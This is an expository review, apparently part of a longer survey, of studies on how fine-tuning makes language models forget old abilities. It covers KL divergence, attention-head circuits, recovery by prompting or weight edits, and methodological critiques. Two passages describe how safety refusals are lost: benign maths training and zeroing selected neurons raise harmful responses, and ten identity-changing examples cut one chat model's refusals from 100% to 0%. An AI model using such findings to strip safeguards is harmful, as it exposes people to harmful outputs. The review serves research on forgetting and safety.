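Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

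To measure forgetting in the language model, they used six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming. Forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the models got better at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly the same with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These scores are benchmark averages, so they may not show some of the forgetting that Harmon and colleagues count question by question.

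Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the fine-tuned model's. The researchers averaged the expression over the new task's prompts, so the measurement requires no data from the old tasks.

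One study examined the relationship in detail in a small network without attention. The network first learned to classify clothes and to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer. The researchers then trained the network only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

This task has many perfect solutions, some much further from the original model than others. Suppose the original model gives each of the five even answers a probability of 0.2. A fine-tuned model that keeps these probabilities has a divergence of 0. One that gives 0.96 to "0" and 0.01 to each of the other four is also always right, but its divergence is about 2.1.

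A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, far more than changes in the weights or activations did:

| Measurement | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 96% |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 93% |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 52–55% |

In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy.

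They also tested whether the divergence mattered more than the training method. They worked out which correct answers would keep the small network closest to its original output, then used those answers for supervised fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. The advantage therefore came from which answers the model learned to give, not from reinforcement learning itself. In the main comparison, the example solutions for mathematics came from another model, DeepSeek R1. Supervised fine-tuning might have done better with examples closer to the original model's own answers.

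### How a model stays close to its original answers

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain this. The model trains on its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers and an offline method that learned from another model's mistakes. The first behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and the second like supervised fine-tuning, so the difference came from training on the model's own answers.

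A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model gives wrong answers half the time and three correct answers 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the correct ones, their new probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The divergence from the fine-tuned model to the original is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the smallest possible value for a model that is always right. If the training examples all use the third correct answer instead, and the model learns to give only that answer, the divergence is log 20, or about 3.

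Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the original model, as measured by the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the original. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions. The divergence in the other direction was the best predictor of forgetting, although both predicted it well in the small network.

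### What the output divergence says about circuits

The amount of weight change predicted forgetting poorly, as in the experiments of Peng and colleagues. Some models changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. However, changes in weights and activations were measured only in the small network, and across the whole network rather than within a circuit, so the measurements could miss a small change in one important component.

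Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparse weight updates an earlier study had reported for reinforcement learning came from the number format used in training, which rounded very small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the model performed just as well and the sparsity disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning protects circuits by changing fewer weights.

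They did find a difference inside the language models. They took fine-tuned models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task and compared each with the original model on how similar its representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs were to one another. The score for this comparison, which is 1 when the pattern of similarities is identical, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Rotating all the representations together would not change this score, so the lower value reflects a change in which texts the model represents as similar.

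This is consistent with both circuit damage and diffuse drift. The comparison does not show which components changed or whether the old benchmarks depended on them. In the small network, the relationship between activation changes and forgetting also differed between training methods, so the amount of change alone did not determine the amount of forgetting.

Another measurement by Shenfeld and colleagues supports gradient interference. Training steps that changed the small network's output more also tended to move its weights in a direction that increased the error on clothes. This helps explain how each step causes forgetting, but it does not involve a circuit. They say they still lack a mechanistic account of why a larger divergence on the new task harms old abilities.

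### Comparing attention heads after the two kinds of training

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* tries to fill this gap by looking for a circuit in the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before and after both kinds of training. The new task was again answering science questions. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning to the resulting model.

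They used learned masks to find the circuits. Each test paired a chemistry question with an altered version, for example one about a different molecule. The model then read the original question while the mask replaced some of its heads' activations with those from the altered version:

$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

If $m_h$ is 0, head $h$ keeps its original activation, and if $m_h$ is 1, it receives the altered one. Training adjusted the masks to make the altered question's answer more likely, with a penalty for replacing too many heads:

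$$L = -\log P(y_{\text{altered}}) + \lambda \sum_h m_h.$$

The heads that remain selected together carry enough information to change the answer. The researchers ran this search separately on the original model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after reinforcement learning.

The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 attention heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the search selected about 265 heads, including 52% of the original circuit. After reinforcement learning, it selected about 296, including 68% of the original circuit. The researchers interpret this as evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it preserves more of the model's circuits.

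They also give separate figures for the two epochs of the runs that produced the models with high scores on the new task:

| | Original heads kept after epoch 1 | Original heads kept after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.8% | 72.5% |

The paper does not explain why the second-epoch figures are higher than the overall figures of 52% and 68%. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning restored some of the circuit in the second epoch. But another of their scores, which measures how strongly the circuit affects the answer, fell from 15.8 to 10.6 over the same period, so the evidence for recovery is mixed.

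### Why the overlap does not establish the cause

The main difficulty is that the researchers looked only for the circuit behind science questions, the task they were training the model on, and not for the circuits behind abilities it might have forgotten. A change in the science circuit may simply be how the model learned the new task. The circuit includes more than half of all heads, so some of these heads probably serve other abilities too, but the overlap cannot show which of those abilities suffered.

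The forgetting is also hard to assess because the paper gives no benchmark scores in its text or tables. It names the same six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used and states that reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities. Without the scores, a reader cannot tell how much either model forgot, or whether the difference was large enough to need an explanation.

Another problem is that the model trained with reinforcement learning had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment compares supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning started from a model that kept 52% of the original circuit, or about 154 heads, at least 48 heads had to return to reach 68%, or about 202. Reinforcement learning would then have recovered part of the circuit rather than preserved it. The epoch figures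 make this harder to follow because they show both models starting with 100% of the original circuit.

Some overlap would also occur by chance. If a search selects 265 of 576 heads at random, it will include 46% of any fixed group on average:

| Model | Heads selected | Share of original circuit expected by chance | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 265 | 46% (137 heads) | 52% (154 heads) |
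| Followed by reinforcement learning | About 296 | 51% (153 heads) | 68% (202 heads) |

The overlap between random selections of these sizes would typically vary by about six heads, so both overlaps are higher than chance would predict. But the overlap for supervised fine-tuning exceeds chance by only about six percentage points. Five points of the 16-point gap between the two models would appear even with random selections, because one circuit is larger than the other.

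Repeating the search on the original model would give a more useful baseline. Learned masks can vary between searches, but the paper reports no repeated runs. If two searches of the unchanged model shared only 70% of their heads, an overlap of 68% after reinforcement learning would show almost no change. If they shared 95%, both kinds of training would have changed the circuit considerably. Repeating the fine-tuning a few times would also show whether the gap between the two methods is reliable.

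The researchers' circuit vulnerability measure does not solve this. It counts a head as vulnerable if its mask value is lower after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning by more than a set margin, so it finds only heads that appear worse off under supervised fine-tuning. A balanced comparison would also count those that appear worse off under reinforcement learning.

The performance scores also do not indicate that a circuit broke. Faithfulness was 1.02 in the original model, 1.04 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.12 after reinforcement learning. Each score appears to describe the circuit found separately in that model. If so, the newly found circuits work, but the scores do not show whether the original one still does. If the scores instead describe the original circuit in each model, it still worked after both kinds of training. Running the original 297 heads in the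 fine-tuned models, as Prakash and colleagues did with the entity-tracking circuit, would show whether the original circuit still works.

The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning changed the most important heads more than others. They measured each head's importance by how much disrupting it lowered the probability of the right answer. Importance had almost no correlation with the change in the head's mask value (−0.125 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 after reinforcement learning), so the changes were not concentrated in the heads the original model depended on most.

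### A larger output change with less forgetting

The paper's results also don't fit well with the explanation that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed. In the paper's discussion, the researchers report that reinforcement learning produced a larger output divergence than supervised fine-tuning but preserved more old abilities. They infer that a model's output may be a poor guide to its internal changes. Yet in the conclusion, they write that reinforcement learning stays closer to the pretrained model, which is true of their circuit measure but not of their output measure.

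The two studies may have measured different divergences. Shenfeld and colleagues used prompts from the new task, while *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* defines its measure on the old benchmarks. A model can change its answers to one set of prompts without changing its answers to the other. The order of training also matters, since a model that has been through both kinds of training has had more opportunity to diverge from the original model.

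The result therefore has several possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have preserved circuits that the output measure cannot detect, or the model may have changed the wording of its answers without losing the abilities. Scores on the old benchmarks and the divergence on both kinds of prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one model, a narrow set of tasks and no feedforward layers.

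### Feedforward neurons and lost refusals

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on feedforward layers in models that became more likely to comply with harmful requests after training on mathematics. The mathematical data contained no harmful material, so the loss of refusals was a side effect, as in ordinary forgetting.

They fine-tuned eight models, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the models' responses to harmful requests were harmful. Training on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions, increased the rate of harmful responses by about 5% on average. Training on similar text that required only copying barely changed the rate, which suggests that the wording of math problems did not cause the increase.

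The kind of reasoning also mattered. The researchers rewrote solutions to include shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation for a first answer instead of checking it. Training on these solutions increased harmful responses in all eight models. The researchers counted fewer harmful responses in five of the eight after training on solutions without the shortcuts.

Yan and colleagues looked for neurons involved in refusal by comparing harmful requests with slightly altered versions that the models were sure to refuse. They selected the feedforward neurons whose activations were consistently higher when a model refused. Zeroing these neurons increased harmful responses by an average of 13.3%, whereas zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced them by 2.2%, so the selected neurons do contribute to refusal.

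These neurons also contribute to mathematics. Switching them off lowered accuracy on mathematical problems by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% for random neurons. Yan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities compete for the same neurons. However, the selection may have favoured neurons that are highly active in general, and removing those would harm many abilities. Random neurons with similar levels of activity would be a better control.

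### Does neuron change predict the loss?

The researchers then measured how much fine-tuning changed the selected neurons. One measure, $\delta_{\text{safe}}^-$, captures how much their activations shrank on harmful requests. Another, $\delta_{\text{math}}^+$, captures how much they grew on mathematical problems. The researchers combined them as

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}^-\,\delta_{\text{math}}^+}{\delta_{\text{safe}}^- + \delta_{\text{math}}^+}.$$

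Reciprocal activation shift (RAS) is the harmonic mean of two changes, so it is high only when both are large. For example, changes of 0.2 and 0.6 give an RAS of 0.3. Training on solutions with shortcuts produced higher RAS values than training on solutions without them in all four models for which this comparison was reported.

To see whether the measure tracked forgetting, they took eight checkpoints from training on GSM8K and correlated it with the change in harmful responses:

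| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS in refusal neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS in random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests only | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| Growth on mathematics only | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence of the output | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

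On average, RAS in the refusal neurons tracked the loss better than RAS in random neurons. This is the most direct evidence here that change in a functionally important group of components accompanies forgetting. Unlike the science circuit result, it also concerns an ability that the model lost.

However, the separate measures are evidence against the simplest version of circuit damage, in which refusals declined because the refusal neurons stopped responding to harmful requests. If that were the cause, shrinkage on those requests should predict the decline, but the average correlation was only 0.08, and it was negative in two models. Growth on mathematics predicted the decline much better, although it does not directly measure any loss of the old function. The neurons may have taken on a new role that interfered with refusal, or their growth may have only indicated how far training had progressed.

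The second possibility is serious because checkpoints from the same training run are not independent. If harmful responses and neuron activity both increase as training continues, they will correlate even if neither causes the other. With only eight checkpoints, a correlation also needs to be about 0.71 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if the checkpoints are treated as independent. Phi3.5-Mini's correlation is only 0.30. Restoring the neurons' original activations in the fine-tuned model would be a stronger test than a correlation.

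The output divergence did not predict the loss consistently either. It was the best predictor of the five measures in OLMo2-1B, but in Mistral-7B a larger divergence went with fewer harmful responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested many complete training runs on general benchmarks, whereas these correlations concern refusals within a single kind of training. Still, the negative correlation in Mistral-7B suggests that the relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found may not hold for every ability.

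Yan and colleagues also found attention heads that contribute to refusal in Qwen3-4B, which can write out its reasoning before answering or leave the space for reasoning empty. When the space was empty, certain heads attended to it, and removing them weakened the internal signal that distinguished refusal from compliance. After training on a reasoning task, the heads still shifted their attention to the empty space, but the model's activations distinguished refusal from compliance less clearly. So an intact attention pattern did not guarantee that the rest of the mechanism still worked. The heads could have begun to copy different information, or feedforward layers could have changed how they used what the heads copied.

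### A claim of severe disruption in 15–23% of heads

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) makes a much broader claim. Its first version, from January 2026, states the circuit-damage hypothesis, describes it as unexplored, and reports severe disruption in 15–23% of attention heads.

Others had explored the hypothesis before this paper appeared. Jain and colleagues examined in 2023 whether a known mechanism survived fine-tuning, and Chhabra and colleagues deliberately corrupted known circuits in GPT-2.

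The 15–23% figure, which would show how widespread the disruption is in very large models, seems unreliable. The paper claims to have measured attention weights, gradients and internal representations, but its models include closed ones accessed through an API. Such an API returns a model's output, not these internals. The paper also gives its maximum model size as 1.5 trillion parameters in one place and 400 billion in another, and its results on whether similar tasks cause more or less forgetting contradict each other.

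The revised version covers twenty models, ten closed and ten open. The closed models' weights are inaccessible, so the paper limits its internal measurements to the open ones. For the closed models, it compares output before and after fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks. It gives an optimiser and batch size for all runs but does not explain how Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov fine-tuned the closed models with them. It also describes the learning rate as both constant and gradually decreasing.

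The location of the greatest drift also changed between versions, from attention weights in the first to feedforward weights in the revised one. In all ten open models, the output matrices of the feedforward layers drifted 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as the query matrices. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both versions, so the choice of models may not fully explain the change, and the paper does not reconcile the findings.

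Other figures in the revised version raise further doubts. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the original coding task is 35.1% after training on both mathematics and medical questions, and another table gives the same accuracy after training on mathematics alone. Across the ten open models, the similarity of the middle layers to their original state has a correlation of about −0.99 with the loss of coding ability. That would be very strong evidence that internal change and forgetting are linked, but it is an unusually close fit for models that differ so much in size and architecture. By comparison, activation changes explained only about half of the variation in the small network of Shenfeld and colleagues.

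Even with reliable data, this similarity measure would describe whole layers, so it could not show that a particular circuit had failed. Checking the figures would require the code, the fine-tuned models and the measurements from individual heads. The first version gives addresses for a code repository and a 10% sample of the data, but it is unclear whether either is available. The revised version says that its code is public, but its data statement gives no address.

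## Tests of whether a lost ability can be recovered

Researchers can try to restore a lost ability instead of comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning. If the ability returns without any training, the model must still contain most of what the ability requires. If it returns after a little retraining, the result is ambiguous, because the retraining may have switched the old circuit back on, repaired it or taught the model the task again.

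The interpretation of a recovery also depends on what the test adds to the model. A reworded prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Removing part of a weight update undoes some of the fine-tuning but does not supply the ability. Inserting a vector from the original model, like cross-model patching, supplies the output of components that may be broken in the fine-tuned model. A failed attempt is harder to interpret than a success, because a different prompt or edit might have worked.

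### Changing the prompt

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposed that forgetting can occur because a fine-tuned model infers the wrong task from the prompt. Palit and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. Such a recovery is strong evidence that the model still has the circuit but wasn't using it, because the weights are the same under both prompts. A simple case is Jain and colleagues' counting model, which stopped counting a's after one marker but still counted them after two others.

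Prompting tests also need a control, because some wordings work better for any model. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 20% of the old questions correctly with the usual wording and 70% with a new one. If the new wording also raises the original model's score from 80% to 85%, then about 5 of the 50 points come from a better prompt, and the other 45 or so reflect recovery.

Worked examples can also indicate the task, and Harmon and colleagues found that they helped models specialised in code. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, however, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that average scores fell further after fine-tuning when the prompt contained examples. They used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on three sequences of language tasks, then tested them on four general benchmarks with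 either no examples or five in the prompt. The result held for all 12 combinations of model and sequence.

The gap was largest for Llama-2-7B-chat after a sequence of classification tasks. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of a text, fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples in the prompt and from 59.0 to 24.2 with them. Jiang and colleagues think the model had come to treat prompts with examples as instances of the new tasks. Fine-tuning may also have impaired in-context learning itself, an effect Lee, Sohn and Lee found in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In either case, the examples could fail to bring out an ability the model still had.

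### Relearning speed and the control it needs

Researchers have long treated faster relearning of forgotten material as a sign that some memory of it remains. Psychologists call this effect savings, and Palit and colleagues note that researchers observed it in neural networks as early as the 1980s. Measuring savings requires knowing how fast a model without the memory would learn the same material.

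Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's accuracy at reading Roman numerals from 90% to 10%, and training on 200 examples brings it back to 80%. A researcher compares it with a second model that had the same pretraining and fine-tuning, except that its pretraining data contained no Roman numerals. The second model also scores 10% before it sees the 200 examples. If the examples raise its accuracy to 75%, they are enough to teach most of the ability, so the original model's recovery is weak evidence that anything survived. If they raise it only to 20%, about 60 of the original model's 70 recovered points depend on something it retained.

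Even then, the model may not have retained the whole circuit. It might still represent the values of I, V and X but have to relearn how to combine them. A head start therefore shows that something useful survived, but the circuit could be either damaged or intact and unused.

*Erased, but Not Gone* took image classifiers trained to forget one class, and controls retrained without that class, and trained both on five examples of it. After two of the forgetting methods, the classifiers reached 90% accuracy on the class in fewer epochs than the controls, and the ranges of epochs did not overlap. After a third method, the class came back within four or five epochs, but accuracy on the other classes was 0%. A classifier could get that result by always predicting the forgotten class, so this is not a real recovery. After a fourth method, the class did not come back within the training budget.

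One way to test for recovery is to retrain the network on unrelated material, which avoids teaching the lost ability directly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that a network could regain knowledge of a deliberately erased clause after training only on other clauses. During this retraining, the weights moved almost exactly along the same line as they had during the erasure, which suggests that the retraining mainly reversed it. In many cases the erasure had changed the weights very little, so quick recovery may mean that a small change was easy to undo, and not necessarily that a complete circuit had survived and only needed the right input.

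### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found another way to ensure that retraining did not teach the model the answers. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people. This was the old task, and it taught the model no new facts, only how to answer questions from what it already knew, which they call task alignment. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

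Within the first 150 steps of training on the new task, accuracy on the first token of the old answers fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained models from different points in training on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could teach the model how to answer but not the facts needed for the test. Models from the first 150 steps answered almost all the test questions correctly. A model from the end of the new task got 96% right, compared with 11% without the retraining.

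The retraining used half of the old task, or about 300,000 questions at six per person, while the new task had 120,000. This matters little for the stored facts, because the model could not have learned the birthdays in the test from other people's birthdays, however many it saw.

If the new task had broken the parts of the recall mechanism that all the facts share, such as the attention heads that extract an attribute, 300,000 questions might well have been enough to rebuild them. The experiment is strong evidence that the stored facts were not destroyed, but the loss could still have come from disuse, readout misalignment or damage to shared components.

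Zheng and colleagues also compared the directions of the weight changes. The first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in much the same space as training on the old task had, and they conclude that these steps undid the old task alignment. Hidden states shifted in the bottom layers, and the shift spread upward. Readout misalignment is therefore plausible, since later layers would have received altered inputs.

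Reversing the weight change was much less successful than retraining. The researchers subtracted part of the change caused by training on the new task, trying many amounts at many stages of training. Accuracy on the old task rose from 11% to 23% when they required the model to answer more than 99% of the new questions correctly, and to 31% when they accepted 96%. The model still had the facts, but subtracting one combined weight change could not restore access to most of them.

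They report a similar pattern in larger models. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed how it described its identity lowered its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because ten refusals might teach any chat model to refuse. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on some earlier tasks fell as low as zero, then rose again during training on other tasks.

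*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that task alignment is usually "only a few tokens deep", so a disturbance at the start of an answer is enough to disrupt it. If so, accuracy on the first token would exaggerate the loss. A researcher could check this by supplying the first few tokens of the answer and seeing whether the model completes it correctly.

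### Adding and subtracting a task's vector

A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When a prompt contains worked examples of a task, certain attention heads write information about the task to the residual stream. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs.

To find the heads, Jiang and colleagues recorded the average output $\bar a_h$ of each head $h$ at the last token of prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples. A prompt might now pair "hot" with "small" and "big" with "cold" before asking about "fast". They replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer $y$:

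$$\mathrm{CE}_h = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

If the probability of "slow" rises from 5% to 25%, the head's causal effect is 20 percentage points. The function vector for a task $T$ is the sum over the set $S$ of the ten heads with the largest effects:

$$\theta_T = \sum_{h \in S} \bar a_h.$$

The vectors changed as the model forgot. In one sequence of tasks, the similarity between the HellaSwag vector and its original version accounted for 87% of the variation in the HellaSwag score. To test whether the change in the vectors caused the forgetting, the researchers added the original vector to the residual stream of the fine-tuned model, which raised the score by 7.3 points on average. They tried five layers and reported the best one, so part of the gain may come from that selection.

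They also subtracted the vector of the task the model had just learned, which in one example raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The four models' original scores ranged from 57.9 to 81.6, so the subtraction recovered at most about half of the loss.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overshadows the old task function rather than overwriting it. The subtraction supports this better than the addition. Adding the original vector supplies what the ten heads used to write, so it could work even if fine-tuning had damaged those heads, and the set of heads with the largest effects did change during training. The addition does show that later layers could still use the old vector, which is evidence against readout misalignment there. The subtraction supplies nothing from the original model, so whatever produced the recovered answers must still have been in the fine-tuned model.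 Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show whether the gain depends on this particular direction.

### Removing part of the weight update

Another approach is to edit the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

each of which reads one direction of the input, $v_i$, and writes one direction of the output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The directions are called singular vectors, and the strengths singular values. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these parts before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the original ones. The researchers call a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest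 directions of each matrix.

They then weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix without retraining the model:

$$W_{\text{edited}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the direction unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes it. The researchers measured forgetting as the increase in loss on text like the model's pretraining data. The results below are for LLaMA-2 7B at $\lambda = 0.3$. The LoRA rank is the maximum number of directions in which training can change each matrix.

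| Fine-tuning data | LoRA rank | Forgetting removed | Change in accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | 46.5% | −15.0% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 29.1% | −5.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 33.3% | −0.1% |
| Code | 16 | 37.5% | −1.6% |
| Code | 64 | 12.7% | −5.0% |
| Code | 256 | 12.8% | −4.3% |

Weakening the intruder dimensions, which are new directions added by fine-tuning, restored some of the old performance without using any examples of the old tasks. These directions must therefore have been interfering with abilities that the model still had. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. But this control is not entirely fair, because weakening an original direction takes the model further from its pretrained state, while weakening an intruder dimension brings it closer. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the LoRA update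 that did not belong to an intruder dimension.

Intruder dimensions also cannot explain forgetting in general, because full fine-tuning introduced hardly any of them in these experiments yet usually caused more forgetting than LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, so their results do not show which abilities returned or which circuits were involved.

Palit and colleagues restored old facts in OLMo 2 1B by removing the strongest direction from each weight update. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might only have undone some of the training. To check, they compared edited and unedited models at the same level of recall for the new facts. Once the model had partly learned those facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one, so the edit did more than undo training.

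The same edit, which removes a shift that all the old facts share, would not work for every kind of forgetting. In the researchers' small associative memory, it barely helped old facts whose answers came from the same list as the new ones, because those facts had declined mainly through changes specific to each of them. When the new answers came from both lists, forgetting was gradual and there was no collapse to reverse.

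### How much stayed lost

The amount left unrecovered depends heavily on the method:

| Test | Share of the loss recovered | Share left unrecovered |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on other old questions (Zheng and colleagues) | About 95% | About 5% |
| Subtracting weight changes from the new task (Zheng and colleagues) | 13–22% | 78–87% |
| Subtracting the new task's function vector, one example (Jiang and colleagues) | At most about half | At least about half |
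| Weakening intruder dimensions to 30% (Shuttleworth and colleagues) | 13–47% | 53–87% |

In the two experiments by Zheng and colleagues, which started from the same kind of loss, retraining recovered several times as much of the lost ability as subtraction did. The share that a test fails to recover is therefore an upper limit on what training destroyed, and that limit can be far above the true amount if the test uses a crude edit.

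The subtraction tests give the clearest support for circuit disuse, because they restored part of the old performance just by removing something new. Readout misalignment remains a good explanation for the results with invented people, where retraining could have adjusted later layers to read shifted features. All of these results are also compatible with some damage, which could explain part of the performance that the edits did not recover. Retraining could also have repaired damage in shared components without the researchers noticing. Jiang and colleagues came closest to studying a circuit, because they identified the heads that carried the task information, but they did not restore those heads' original inputs to see whether the heads still worked.

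### When an ability stops being recoverable

The timing of the test also affects the result. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked forgetting long after the transformers they studied had stopped showing the old behaviour. They trained the transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels, where a symbol at each level could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. They then fine-tuned the transformers on sequences that used only half of these expansion rules.

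The deleted pairs' share of the model's output soon fell from about 50% to nearly zero, but the model could still interpret them. When a deleted pair replaced an equivalent one earlier in the sequence, the model's internal representation hardly changed, and it could still predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. A recovery test before that decline would probably have succeeded.

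The learning rate $\eta$ offers a clue to the cause of the later loss. The model was trained with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps each weight's step close to $\eta$ in size. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to

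$$\frac{1}{\eta} \;\text{ for a steady push}, \qquad \frac{1}{\eta^2} \;\text{ for random movement.}$$

Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change happen three times as fast and a random one nine times as fast. Across three learning rates, the loss of the behaviour scaled like a steady change, while the loss of the representations scaled like a random one. The researchers also changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely enough. The representations still deteriorated on the same schedule, so continued suppression of the old behaviour did not cause their loss.

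This fits diffuse drift better than the idea that training on the new task specifically disrupts an old circuit. Under diffuse drift, old components may still eventually stop working because random changes accumulate throughout the network. Luo and colleagues tracked representations and predictions but did not trace a circuit, so they cannot tell whether the drift weakened many components or disabled one link the others depended on.

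The recoverable period can also be short. The researchers trained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced French text before about step 100, but relearned it much less readily after that. When they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to prefer one style of code formatting, disappearance from the output and loss of easy recovery were separate stages only in some cases. The new data in the main experiments were also a narrower selection of the old data. When the researchers trained on new rules instead, the model forgot and then relearned.

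## Tests of whether protecting a circuit prevents forgetting

Researchers can also try to stop a model from losing an ability. If fine-tuning causes forgetting by damaging a particular circuit, freezing that circuit's weights should preserve the ability, and do so better than freezing the same number of weights elsewhere.

An experiment that freezes an old task's circuit during fine-tuning needs a control that freezes an equally large random set of components. Suppose fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the old task from 90% to 40%, but only to 80% when the circuit is frozen. If freezing the random set keeps accuracy at 75%, then 35 of the 40 points saved come from training fewer weights, and only 5 depend on the choice of the circuit. A second control should freeze weights that matter to the model in general, since freezing them might protect the old task just as well. The models being compared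 must also learn the new task equally well, because a model that learns less usually forgets less.

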